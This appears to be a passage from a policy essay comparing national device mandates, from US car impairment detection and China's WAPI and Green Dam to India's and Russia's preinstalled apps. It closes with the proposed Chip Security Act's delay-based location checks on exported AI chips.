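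Much of that misinformation uses the phrase "kill switch", which opponents of location checks also apply to AI chips. Some social media posts claimed that the government would be able to turn off cars remotely from 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) reject this claim. Section 24220 describes a system inside the car that responds to its own sensors, and its definition does not require a signal from the police or any other authority. Even Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), which opposes the mandate, concedes that the law creates no universal remote control. The 2027 date is also wrong, because carmakers would need at least 18 to 24 months to fit a finished sensor into their vehicles.

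The critics' better argument is that the car could automatically refuse to let someone drive. Blaze Media asks what happens when the government requires a machine to make that decision. Thomas Massie, a Republican representative from Kentucky, raises a similar objection and considers the system a violation of civil liberties, according to Soha's *Công nghệ chống lái xe khi say rượu*, a Vietnamese summary of a *Car and Driver* article. Privacy and hacking are also open questions. NHTSA has asked what data the systems should store and whether outsiders could interfere with them, and the answers will depend on the rule and on each carmaker's design.

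Carmakers object mainly to the risk of false positives. Soha reports that their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned that even occasional wrong readings from an immature system could obstruct law-abiding drivers. The alliance had already told NHTSA, in response to a 2020 request for information, that cameras' ability to identify "high-functioning individuals impaired by alcohol" was "unknown, but likely poor". It thought that systems measuring alcohol directly before a trip did not have this limitation. Carmakers have a commercial interest in avoiding a costly mandate and angry customers, but their account of the state of the technology agrees with NHTSA's.

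In a survey by Johns Hopkins researchers, which NHTSA described as relatively small, 63.4% of respondents supported the mandate, and 64.9% agreed that all new cars should have a sensor to stop people over the legal limit from driving. That statement describes a sensor that stops only people over the limit, so the result does not show how many would still agree after their own car had refused to start when they were sober, the kind of experience that turned drivers against the seat-belt interlock.

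### The House vote and the position in late 2026

Republican legislators have tried to rescind the mandate since Congress approved it, and Massie co-sponsors a repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act of 2025. He also proposed an amendment to defund the mandate, which the House rejected 268 to 164 in January 2026. The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reports that the requirement remained in effect. If the Secretary uses the full extension, the final rule is due by 15 November 2027.

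Congress kept the mandate even though critics had attacked it for years as a threat to every driver and warned of lockouts. But no car yet contains the system, so the burden on drivers was still only a prediction, whereas Congress turned against the seat-belt interlock after drivers had used it. The vote therefore seems to be weak evidence against the political view, since it tells us little about how Congress would react if the system wrongly locked out drivers millions of times.

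### Warnings in Europe

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 also requires driver monitoring in new cars, but only systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers. These systems do not lock anyone out, so a false positive only causes an unnecessary alert. The regulation also requires carmakers to make it easier to install a separate alcohol interlock, but does not require the interlock itself. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, plans to go somewhat further and assess the detection of drunk driving, with a target of about 2032.

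Warnings suit drowsy drivers better than drunk ones. In the Iowa research, drowsy drivers who received alerts controlled the car better and drifted out of their lanes less often than those who received none. A tired driver can stop and rest, but a drunk driver needs hours to recover and may be in no state to heed a warning. The European approach avoids the burden that ended the American interlock, but it cannot stop the drivers who cause most of the harm that section 24220 addresses.

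NHTSA is studying milder measures alongside a lockout. In a notice with comments due in February 2026, it proposed research on a dashboard light for the new technology. It is also considering whether to use its rating programme to tell buyers which cars have impairment detection. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include such features in the criteria for its top award by 2030. Ratings would allow sensors to be proven in cars that people had chosen to buy, but they would not satisfy section 24220, which requires every new passenger car to have technology that prevents or limits driving when it detects impairment.

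## National device mandates against global vendors and trade pressure

Carmakers cannot escape the impaired-driving mandate without giving up the American market, which few could afford to do. A government has less power over a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere and sells nearly the same product in every country. On the political view, the outcome depends mainly on what each side would lose if the company stopped selling there. China tried to impose a wireless encryption standard in 2003 and filtering software in 2009, and India tried to put a government app on every new phone in 2025. The Chinese government gave way both times, and the Indian government did so within a week. Russia, by contrast, has required domestic software on new devices since 2021 and keeps adding to the list, although Apple has refused to install the state-backed messenger.

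### China's wireless encryption standard

In May 2003 China issued two security standards for wireless networks, which were to become compulsory on 1 December. They would require all wireless equipment sold in the country to use WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a Chinese method of encrypting the radio link and checking which devices may join a network. WAPI was incompatible with the international Wi-Fi standard.

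WAPI is a borderline case of a built-in control, because encryption protects the user and the American complaints concerned trade, not surveillance. But outsiders could not check what WAPI did. According to a speaker at a conference of ANSI, the American standards institute, China disclosed the algorithm only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend. The United States had similarly kept Clipper's cipher secret a decade earlier.

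Because the algorithm was secret, foreign chip makers had to work with one of the 24 Chinese firms that had it to build WAPI (iTnews, *China backs off WAPI deadline*). A foreign manufacturer could ask for a partner but had no guarantee of getting one (Consortium Standards Bulletin, 2019). Western chip makers also feared sharing their most valuable designs in a country that did little to protect intellectual property. China published its list of partners in December 2003, a month after lobbying persuaded it to move the deadline to 1 June 2004.

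After technical talks failed, American companies turned to their own government. Internet News' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline* reports that trade associations, including the semiconductor industry's, wrote to the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, in February 2004. Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each announced that they would stop selling the affected products in China once the rule took effect. In March, Zoellick, Secretary of State Colin Powell and Commerce Secretary Don Evans sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers. According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, they argued that rules compelling technology transfer were incompatible with China's trade commitments. He considers the letter an implicit threat to bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

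The American side also gave China a way to back down. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Top US officials successfully defend IEEE's WiFi standard*, the standards body behind Wi-Fi declined to take sides and spoke of including countries such as China in its work. On 21 April 2004, after a day of trade talks, Vice Premier Wu Yi said China had dropped the June requirement, which the US trade office (USTR) recorded as an indefinite suspension. China agreed to revise WAPI with international standards bodies, and The Register (2004) reported that the two sides would work to integrate it into existing standards.

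Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, considers the episode typical of Chinese technical barriers to trade in high technology, and finds it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi. China had suspended the mandate but had not given up the standard. Apple's first official iPhone for China went on sale in 2009 without Wi-Fi, and the version that restored Wi-Fi the next year also supported WAPI. Adding WAPI alongside Wi-Fi was a much smaller demand than replacing Wi-Fi with WAPI.

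The dispute fits poorly with the supplier view, because wireless chips did come from a few companies, but those companies jointly refused to comply. Chinese computer makers also used their chips, so a boycott would have hurt the industry the standard was meant to help.

### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave computer manufacturers six weeks' notice that all new PCs sold after 1 July must come with filtering software called Green Dam Youth Escort. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* explains that the government was buying the rights so that the public could use the program for free. The developer, Jinhui Computer System Engineering, reportedly had little or no experience with widely used software.

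The government's stated aim was to protect children from pornography, but Green Dam also blocked political material. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, three computer scientists at the University of Michigan, reported in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (11 June 2009) that any website a Green Dam user visited could take control of the PC.

The flaw arose because Green Dam copied the address of every page into a fixed-size space in the computer's memory when checking whether to block it. A malicious site could use an address too long for that space, overwriting neighbouring memory and allowing the site to run its own instructions on the computer. The researchers also found that the software's developer, or someone impersonating it, could install other code through updates to the list of blocked sites. They found these problems in less than 12 hours of testing. On 18 June they reported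 that problems remained after several patches.

Green Dam's flaws are strong evidence for the security view's claim that a mandated function can weaken a device, though the reason differs from the one Abelson and colleagues gave for key escrow. The flaws came from careless programming, which a better company might have avoided. The mandate would have put them on every new PC in China, where buyers could otherwise have chosen another filter or none.

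Chinese users also tested the program and published their findings. According to Global Voices, they found that it ran only on Windows and had no effect on Firefox users. American technology groups asked China to reconsider. On 24 June the press reported that US Trade Representative Ron Kirk and Commerce Secretary Gary Locke had written to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, expressing concern that the requirement broke WTO rules.

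Under those rules a country may regulate products for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting children, but may not restrict trade more than that purpose requires. Kirk's statement, quoted in the conservative magazine The New American, followed this test closely. He accepted the aim but called the mandate "an unnecessary and unjustified means to achieve that objective", partly because the software was technically flawed and partly because manufacturers and consumers could not choose a different filter. Internet News' *U.S. Deplores China's Flawed Green Dam* reported that the State Department also raised concerns about the free flow of information.

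China postponed the requirement on 30 June, the day before the deadline. That August the minister said that individual buyers would not have to install the software, though schools and internet cafés would. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* (2009) attributes the delay to bugs and widespread protests. The trade objections, the security findings and the protests came within the same few weeks and reinforced one another, so their effects are hard to separate. The Michigan analysis gave American officials a reason to call the mandate unnecessary. An analyst interviewed in eWeek's *Chinese Green Dam Software Blocks Falun Gong and Other Content* thought the Michigan findings could also give China an excuse to delay without admitting that the policy was wrong.

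### India's Sanchar Saathi order

On 28 November 2025, India's telecoms ministry privately ordered selected phone makers, including Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi, to install Sanchar Saathi, a government security app, on every new phone within 90 days and to prevent users from disabling it. They also had to send the app to phones already in the supply chain through software updates. Reuters obtained a copy of the order, and TRT World's *India wants its non-deletable cyber safety app on every new phone* describes its terms.

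The Sanchar Saathi app lets users check a phone's IMEI, the identification number that networks use to block stolen handsets and that criminals copy or fake. Users can also report suspicious calls and block a lost phone through a central register. The government credited the app with recovering more than 700,000 phones since its launch that January. But more than five million people had already chosen to download it, so the order would add only users who had not chosen to install it.

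Critics worried about surveillance. Apple's internal policies forbid it to install any government or third-party app before selling a phone, according to an unnamed Reuters source with direct knowledge. Apple made no public comment, so its refusal is known only from press reports. Ellis-Petersen (2025) writes in *Government withdraws order to pre-install state security app after privacy backlash* that Google also made clear it would not comply.

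The ministry withdrew the order on 3 December, five days after issuing it, without conceding the privacy argument. According to Outlook Business' *DoT Revokes Mandatory Sanchar Saathi Preload on Phones Amid Privacy Backlash*, the ministry said that about 600,000 people had registered in a single day and that "increasing acceptance" made compulsion unnecessary. The row had presumably publicised the app. Opposition inside India was also strong enough that the government might have withdrawn the order without any pressure from Apple.

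Within weeks, in January 2026, the authority behind Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, proposed a similar plan. It asked the IT ministry to talk to phone makers about preloading its app. Techlusive's *Aadhaar app on new phones?* (2026) describes this as a request, not an order. Apple and Samsung raised security concerns, the IT ministry did not support a mandate, and in April the authority confirmed it had dropped the idea. Biometric Update's *India will not force smartphone makers to preinstall Aadhaar app* counts this as the government's sixth attempt to require state-backed apps on phones. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected that the practice had "no legislative foundation".

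The many attempts suggest that the Indian government loses little by proposing these mandates. Each retreat applied to only one app, so officials could still propose another.

### Russia's preinstalled apps and the Max messenger

Russia passed a statute in 2019 and has a list of required software that the government can add to by decree. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that smartphones, tablets and computers have had to carry Russian programs since 2021. In August 2025 the government added Max, a messenger from the Russian technology company VK, to the list for all devices sold from 1 September. It also extended the requirement to carry RuStore, a Russian app store already on Android phones, to Apple's devices from the same date.

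A preinstalled map or office program is not a built-in control, because it gives the state no information and blocks nothing on its behalf. The Russian messaging app Max is closer to one. It has no end-to-end encryption, which would keep messages readable only to the people in the conversation, and according to Lautier, in *Moscou veut forcer Apple à préinstaller une messagerie*, it openly commits to giving users' data to the authorities on request. The European Union claims that Russia's security service, the FSB, supervised its development. Daily Sabah's *Russia orders state-backed WhatsApp rival pre-installed on phones, tablets* reports that Russian state media reject the accusation of spying and say Max asks for fewer permissions than WhatsApp or Telegram. Fewer permissions would not rule out spying, because the state could read messages on the company's servers without any special permission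 on the phone.

Most Android phone manufacturers have complied, and Apple has become the main holdout. Apple removed Max from its App Store in June 2026. The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026) reports that Apple cited sanctions without specifying which, and that a Russian minister said the removal affected more than 20 million iPhone users. Google also removed Max from its store after the EU sanctioned VK and Max's developer on 13 July. Android users could still get it from RuStore. *What we know about removal of Max and VK apps* (2026), by the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that it was also available from Samsung's and Xiaomi's stores.

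Russia's competition regulator gave Apple until 15 July to comply with its app preinstallation rules. On 27 July an iPhone operating system update met part of the demand by making it possible to preinstall a Russian search engine. Max and RuStore were still missing, and the regulator opened a case on 3 August. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Antitrust Case Against Apple Over App Preinstallation Rules* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 4 billion roubles ($49.6 million), which is about what Apple earns in an hour.

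Lautier doubts that the case will change anything, since Apple stopped official sales in Russia in March 2022 and earns nothing from the iPhones that other traders import. Russia may still be able to collect a fine. CNews' *Российские власти грозят Apple штрафом в 4 миллиарда из-за дискриминации «Яндекса»* (2026) reports that Apple paid an earlier penalty of 1.12 billion roubles after leaving the market. But Apple could not easily install Max, because doing so would breach Western sanctions, according to AppleInsider.ru's *Внезапно*.

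### Why the Russian rules held

The Russian rules took effect almost a year before Apple left, so sanctions and the departure of vendors cannot explain how the rules began. Apple had by then accepted a compromise in which a new iPhone showed a list of Russian apps during set-up, which the owner could decline. The early demand was also modest. It covered ordinary consumer apps, and manufacturers did not have to change any hardware or hand over designs.

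The vendors' departures probably made it easier for Russia to widen the rules. Companies that had stopped selling there could no longer threaten to leave, and after 2022 no American trade official was likely to negotiate on Apple's behalf. The remaining manufacturers had a strong reason to keep a market that their rivals had left. Many were Chinese, and China had not joined the sanctions. Russia also restricted Max's competitors. International IDEA's *Russian Federation* (2025) describes how the communications regulator blocked calls on WhatsApp and Telegram as Max became compulsory. In February 2026, the state blocked WhatsApp altogether.

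The same break with the West limited the mandate's effect. Without it, Apple might have offered Max in the set-up list, as it had other Russian apps. Instead, sanctions removed Max from the two largest app stores. The mandate still worked on Android, but iPhones became some of the few phones in Russia without the state's messenger.

Preinstalling an app also does not ensure that people use it. Radio Svoboda's *Приложения VK и мессенджера Max удалили из Google Play* reported in July 2026 that Max had not become widespread despite official support. The state has also ordered residents' and school chats to move to Max, according to onana.ru's *Обновился список обязательных предустановленных приложений*. This order suggests that officials did not expect preinstallation to be enough.

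Russia's requirement has not yet reached the ten-year threshold for a control that lasted, but the government is still expanding it. Новиков (2026), in *На все смартфоны в России с 2027 года обяжут предустанавливать MAX*, reports a list of 40 apps to be preinstalled on devices sold from 1 January 2027. The government also plans to require RuStore on smart televisions, although the digital ministry stresses that owners need not use it (Sobaka.ru, *Установка RuStore на «умных» телевизорах станет обязательной*).

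### How states and vendors bargain

A large market gives a government leverage only over companies that would lose a lot by leaving. Apple made an estimated 4.5% of India's 735 million smartphones, or about 33 million, and the rest ran Android. Apple could therefore resist at less risk than Xiaomi or Samsung. India also wanted Apple's factories, so it might have lost more than phone sales in a confrontation. China's market attracted Intel in 2004, but Chinese industry needed Intel's chips. Russia had little left to offer Apple, so Apple responded to the threat of a fine only by changing the search engine.

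Companies often say a national mandate would force them to make a separate product. India's hardware manufacturers' association warned that preloading Aadhaar would require dedicated production lines and raise costs. This argument is more convincing for a wireless chip than for an app. Router makers already adjust identical hardware with a country code, and phone makers sell different software in different regions. With WAPI, the larger burden was that a company would have to share technology with a partner.

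Vendors probably worry more about other countries copying a mandate than about the cost of one country's version. If Apple installed a government app for India, it would have trouble explaining to other governments why it refused theirs. A blanket policy against such apps lets the company treat a refusal as a rule rather than a judgement about one state. But the rule is not absolute. Lautier notes that Apple permits rival app stores only where the law compels it to, in the EU and Japan. Apple can therefore confine a concession to certain countries, but a demand it accepts in one large market can also appear in another. Russia's competition regulator already draws such parallels, saying that authorities in several countries, including BRICS members, are examining complaints against Apple.

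Help from the vendor's home government was most important in the WAPI dispute, where officials could link the standard to wider trade talks and a possible WTO case. Vendors also had this help in the Green Dam dispute. Accounts of the Sanchar Saathi dispute credit Indian critics and the companies themselves, so a vendor can win without diplomatic support if it has allies inside the country. A home government can also limit what a vendor can do, as Western sanctions did by making a deal over Max unlawful. Apple's refusal in Russia is therefore weaker evidence of corporate resistance than its refusal in India.

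A vendor's home government can change its position on device mandates when it wants a control of its own. In 2004 and 2009 the United States argued that China should not dictate the security functions of products that global companies sold there. The Chip Security Act would require American companies to add a security mechanism to chips for foreign customers, and China has already questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in its products. The cases differ legally because the earlier complaints concerned conditions on imports while the act concerns exports, and trade rules allow governments wide discretion over national security. The commercial objection is similar, since a foreign buyer who distrusts the American government has the same reason to avoid a chip with an American control that American companies had to avoid a secret Chinese cipher.

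A company also has fewer defences against its own government. Intel could threaten to leave China, but Nvidia cannot credibly threaten to leave the United States, where it has its headquarters and many of its designers. No friendly trade ministry will argue its case either. Its best argument is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. That argument did much to end key escrow, but how well it works depends on whether those customers have another supplier.

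## Location checks on AI chips

The Chip Security Act would require safeguards against smuggling for exported AI chips. It tests how much a state can demand of companies that cannot threaten to leave. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed it.

On the supplier view the control will last, while on the security view it will drive foreign customers away. A statute would give the Commerce Department the express authority that the FCC lacked over the broadcast flag, so on the political view much depends on whether those customers have another supplier. These customers run data centres and employ engineers, so they will know about the control from the start, unlike the owners of colour printers.

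### Measuring distance by delay

The maximum distance in a location check depends on the speed of light, about 300 km in a millisecond, which no signal can exceed. In the usual design:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
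3. The server halves the time that the exchange took and multiplies it by the speed of light.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, because a signal can travel no faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China and Hainan, since Hainan is more than 1,900 km away and the mainland is farther. A 20-millisecond reply would only place the chip within 3,000 km, an area that includes Guangzhou and Hong Kong.

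Real signals are slower than this. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore probably within 1,000 km. The server still has to assume the speed of light in a vacuum, because a smuggler might use a radio link, which is almost as fast.

Extra delay can only make a chip appear farther away. A smuggler can slow a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is outside China. A slow reply is poor evidence that the chip is in China, because a busy network also slows replies. The server can reduce this problem by repeating the test and keeping the fastest result.

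The method needs more servers near China's borders. Bangkok is about 800 km from Chinese territory, so a chip there would have to answer a Bangkok server within about 5 milliseconds to prove it had not crossed the border.

### What a location check cannot show

The test shows a chip's rough position at one moment, but not who is using it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent foreign computing power without importing any components. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every test while a Chinese developer trained a model on it. The Commerce Department addressed remote access separately in an interim rule issued on 16 November 2026.

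Location checks are also irrelevant to chips that the US government allows China to buy. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. They add that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later said it had halted deliveries of the model concerned, the H200.

A chip that does not answer a location check may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Someone who managed to extract the chip's secret key could answer from a computer in a permitted country, and the server would then measure the distance to that computer instead of the chip. Inspectors could use a suspicious result only to decide where to look.

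### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the most recent full text, which is much milder, as an addition to the House defence bill in June 2026. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
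|---|---|---|
| Required safeguard | Location verification on every covered product | Any mechanism that Commerce accepts, including audits, attestations and ping-based checks |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Products | Chips and computers in listed export-control classes | Data-centre products within similar classes |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
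| Smuggled chips | Study of ways to modify how they function | No such study |

Under the attestation option in the June text, an American company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This option would suit American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad, because their chips might never have to send a signal.

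Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to make them final. A study of improvements would follow within two years of enactment, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to require any of them. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that stronger mechanisms might arrive four years after the act. She also objects that the audits at customers' sites need only be "periodic", not unannounced. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. She compares the provision unfavourably with nuclear inspections.

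The bill softened further between March and June. The committee version that Rehman quotes required a rule making companies tell Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty. Commerce may also record the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to. Without the reporting duty or the record, Commerce might never learn that a chip had stopped responding to a company's checks.

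The June text includes several limits that answer the critics. It should not be read as directing Commerce to require:

- a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that may hinder what a chip can do;
- a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware;
- any mechanism for chips inside the United States or for products that are not meant for AI data centres.

The June wording provides that the act does not "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, so the act cannot be read as an order to do so. But it does not expressly forbid Commerce from requiring one under another power, and the same list preserves the department's existing powers to enforce export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches therefore goes further than the June wording.

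### Smuggling and the case for the act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42 to 0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which has no tally. Neither account mentions opposition. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they do not reach the Chinese military.

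Criminal cases gave the bill much of its momentum. Bloomberg Government reported that it gained urgency when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In a statement relayed by Asianet Newsable, the House committee on China said the Justice Department had charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The department had also indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 over alleged shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. The committee concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had built its model with restricted Nvidia chips.

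These are allegations and a committee's findings, but other evidence supports the basic claim. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows how many. Infobae reports that Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and the press insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. This may be true of the total, but it is a strange defence given a single alleged conspiracy worth billions. The comparison also overlooks that export controls are meant to limit the best chips in particular.

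Supporters also offer exporters something in return. The 2025 Senate bill included the hope that making chips harder to smuggle would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes in its first report. This is weaker than the exemption CNAS proposed, because exporters cannot rely on a request for recommendations.

### The objections

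The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the association calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Being new and untested is a separate problem from being infeasible, because a new and untested mechanism might work well after a trial.

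The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the security argument in more detail. Manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries as elsewhere, so a flaw in the mechanism might let attackers locate or disable chips in American government, military and infrastructure systems. The center based its warning about disabling chips on the Senate bill's study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which the June text omits. Its warning about location still applies if manufacturers put the same firmware in every chip, because the act's exemption for chips in the United States only means that nobody there has to use the function.

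Besides warning about Clipper in its August 2025 post, Nvidia listed uses of its processors, from hospital scanners to air-traffic radar, and compared a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company accepts software that monitors chips with the owner's knowledge and consent, which it distinguishes from a permanent function that the owner cannot control.

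This is a good argument against a kill switch but a much weaker one against a location check that times a chip's reply. Unlike Clipper, such a check needs no access to a customer's data. A thief who stole a chip's signing key could use it to lie about where the chip was, but that would harm export enforcement more than it would harm the chip's owner. Location checks are more like Clipper in requiring foreign customers to trust an American control.

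### Whether chips can be tracked

Foster says Nvidia privately disagreed with the industry's claim that the checks are infeasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said company representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in the answer, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

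Nvidia's own products support his argument. In December 2025, three months before the Semiconductor Industry Association objected, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia now requires overseas neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

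According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence relies on an open-source program that customers install on their servers, which sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two most recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot confirm those chips this way. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool also uses communication delays to judge whether a chip is in an authorised place. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia had not explained exactly how it would verify locations during audits or when the requirement would begin. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia had not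 disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that locating chips is "infeasible" when their owners cooperate. It is weaker evidence about owners who don't. A smuggler can remove chips from the servers that run the program, and older chips offer no proof that the reported hardware is real. An honest neocloud will probably install the program while a dishonest one will look for a way around it, so the number of chips covered is a poor measure of how much smuggling the program prevents. The requirement also fits awkwardly with Nvidia's 2025 statement, because the companies concerned can no longer choose whether to use the program, although customers can still read its source code.

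In an independent assessment, CSET researchers compared several methods by their accuracy, their security, how easily they could be repeated and how far regulators could verify the results. They preferred timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, video inspections and sending chips in for checking. Timed replies are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better, because a server can test another chip without anyone travelling.

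CSET concludes that such a system could operate at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it also warns that the system has significant shortcomings, which limit its value and have received too little attention. The findings support neither the industry's claim that the system is infeasible nor supporters' claim that it would find most smuggled chips.

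CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, then having Commerce mandate the best one after a trial. The bill's June text broadly matches this. CSET also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and having an independent operator run the servers. The June text is weaker on both points because it makes the government's record of locations optional and does not require an independent operator. Fleet Intelligence also lacks an independent operator, since its data goes to Nvidia, which would lose sales if it found that a large customer was diverting chips.

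### China's questioning of Nvidia

China was suspicious of American chips before any American law required a location check. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act was then a bill less than three months old, and no committee had approved it. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a location check or a kill switch, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Nvidia's post about Clipper appeared the following week, so it was probably addressed to Chinese customers as well as to Congress.

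Parameter, a financial news site, reports that Beijing also warned Nvidia against adding vulnerabilities to its products, and that officials blocked Chinese technology companies from buying its hardware after national security reviews. Suspicion alone can evidently lead a government to refuse a product. Nvidia could not easily disprove the accusation, because customers cannot practically examine every circuit in a modern processor. This may explain why the company attacked the proposal so strongly in public even if, as Foster says, it could comply. Nvidia had to persuade buyers that its chips had no such function, and every bill that proposed one made this harder.

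The effect on sales is difficult to measure. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and the security reviews may have been a pretext for discouraging purchases of foreign ones. American export rules were also restricting sales at the time. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Neither figure can be used to separate the effect of distrust from that of the rules.

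China's reaction may also be a poor predictor of how other customers would respond. The check exists to keep chips out of China, so Chinese buyers have the most reason to object. A data centre in Malaysia has less to fear from proving that its chips are there, particularly if this makes it easier to obtain more. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in the region, who would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers win approval. He is more worried about delays and about rules "vilifying an entire region", since Commerce now requires licences for countries including Malaysia and Singapore. His comments suggest that customers may accept location checks in exchange for access to chips, but one reseller cannot speak for customers who could buy from another country.

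Under the House's June text, Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year. It could waive the requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with the supply of foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed justification at least 30 days in advance. These conditions would make a waiver difficult, but the bill's inclusion of one shows that the drafters took seriously the argument that ended key escrow.

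### The route to the defence bill

A scandal at Nvidia and concern about smuggling increased support for the Chip Security Act. In late October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. Beijing called the espionage claim unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

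The Senate's defence bill already included the act by then, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed for the final package, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Eastland's sources said the text of the act and two related bills had changed little.

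A year earlier the same process had produced the opposite result. Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips, from the previous defence bill. The comparison is imperfect because that measure threatened sales more directly than a location check does. Still, Nvidia's political position had changed over the year, while the chips and their manufacturers had changed little. This supports the political view of how mandates pass, but it doesn't show whether a mandate passed at a moment of anger will be well run.

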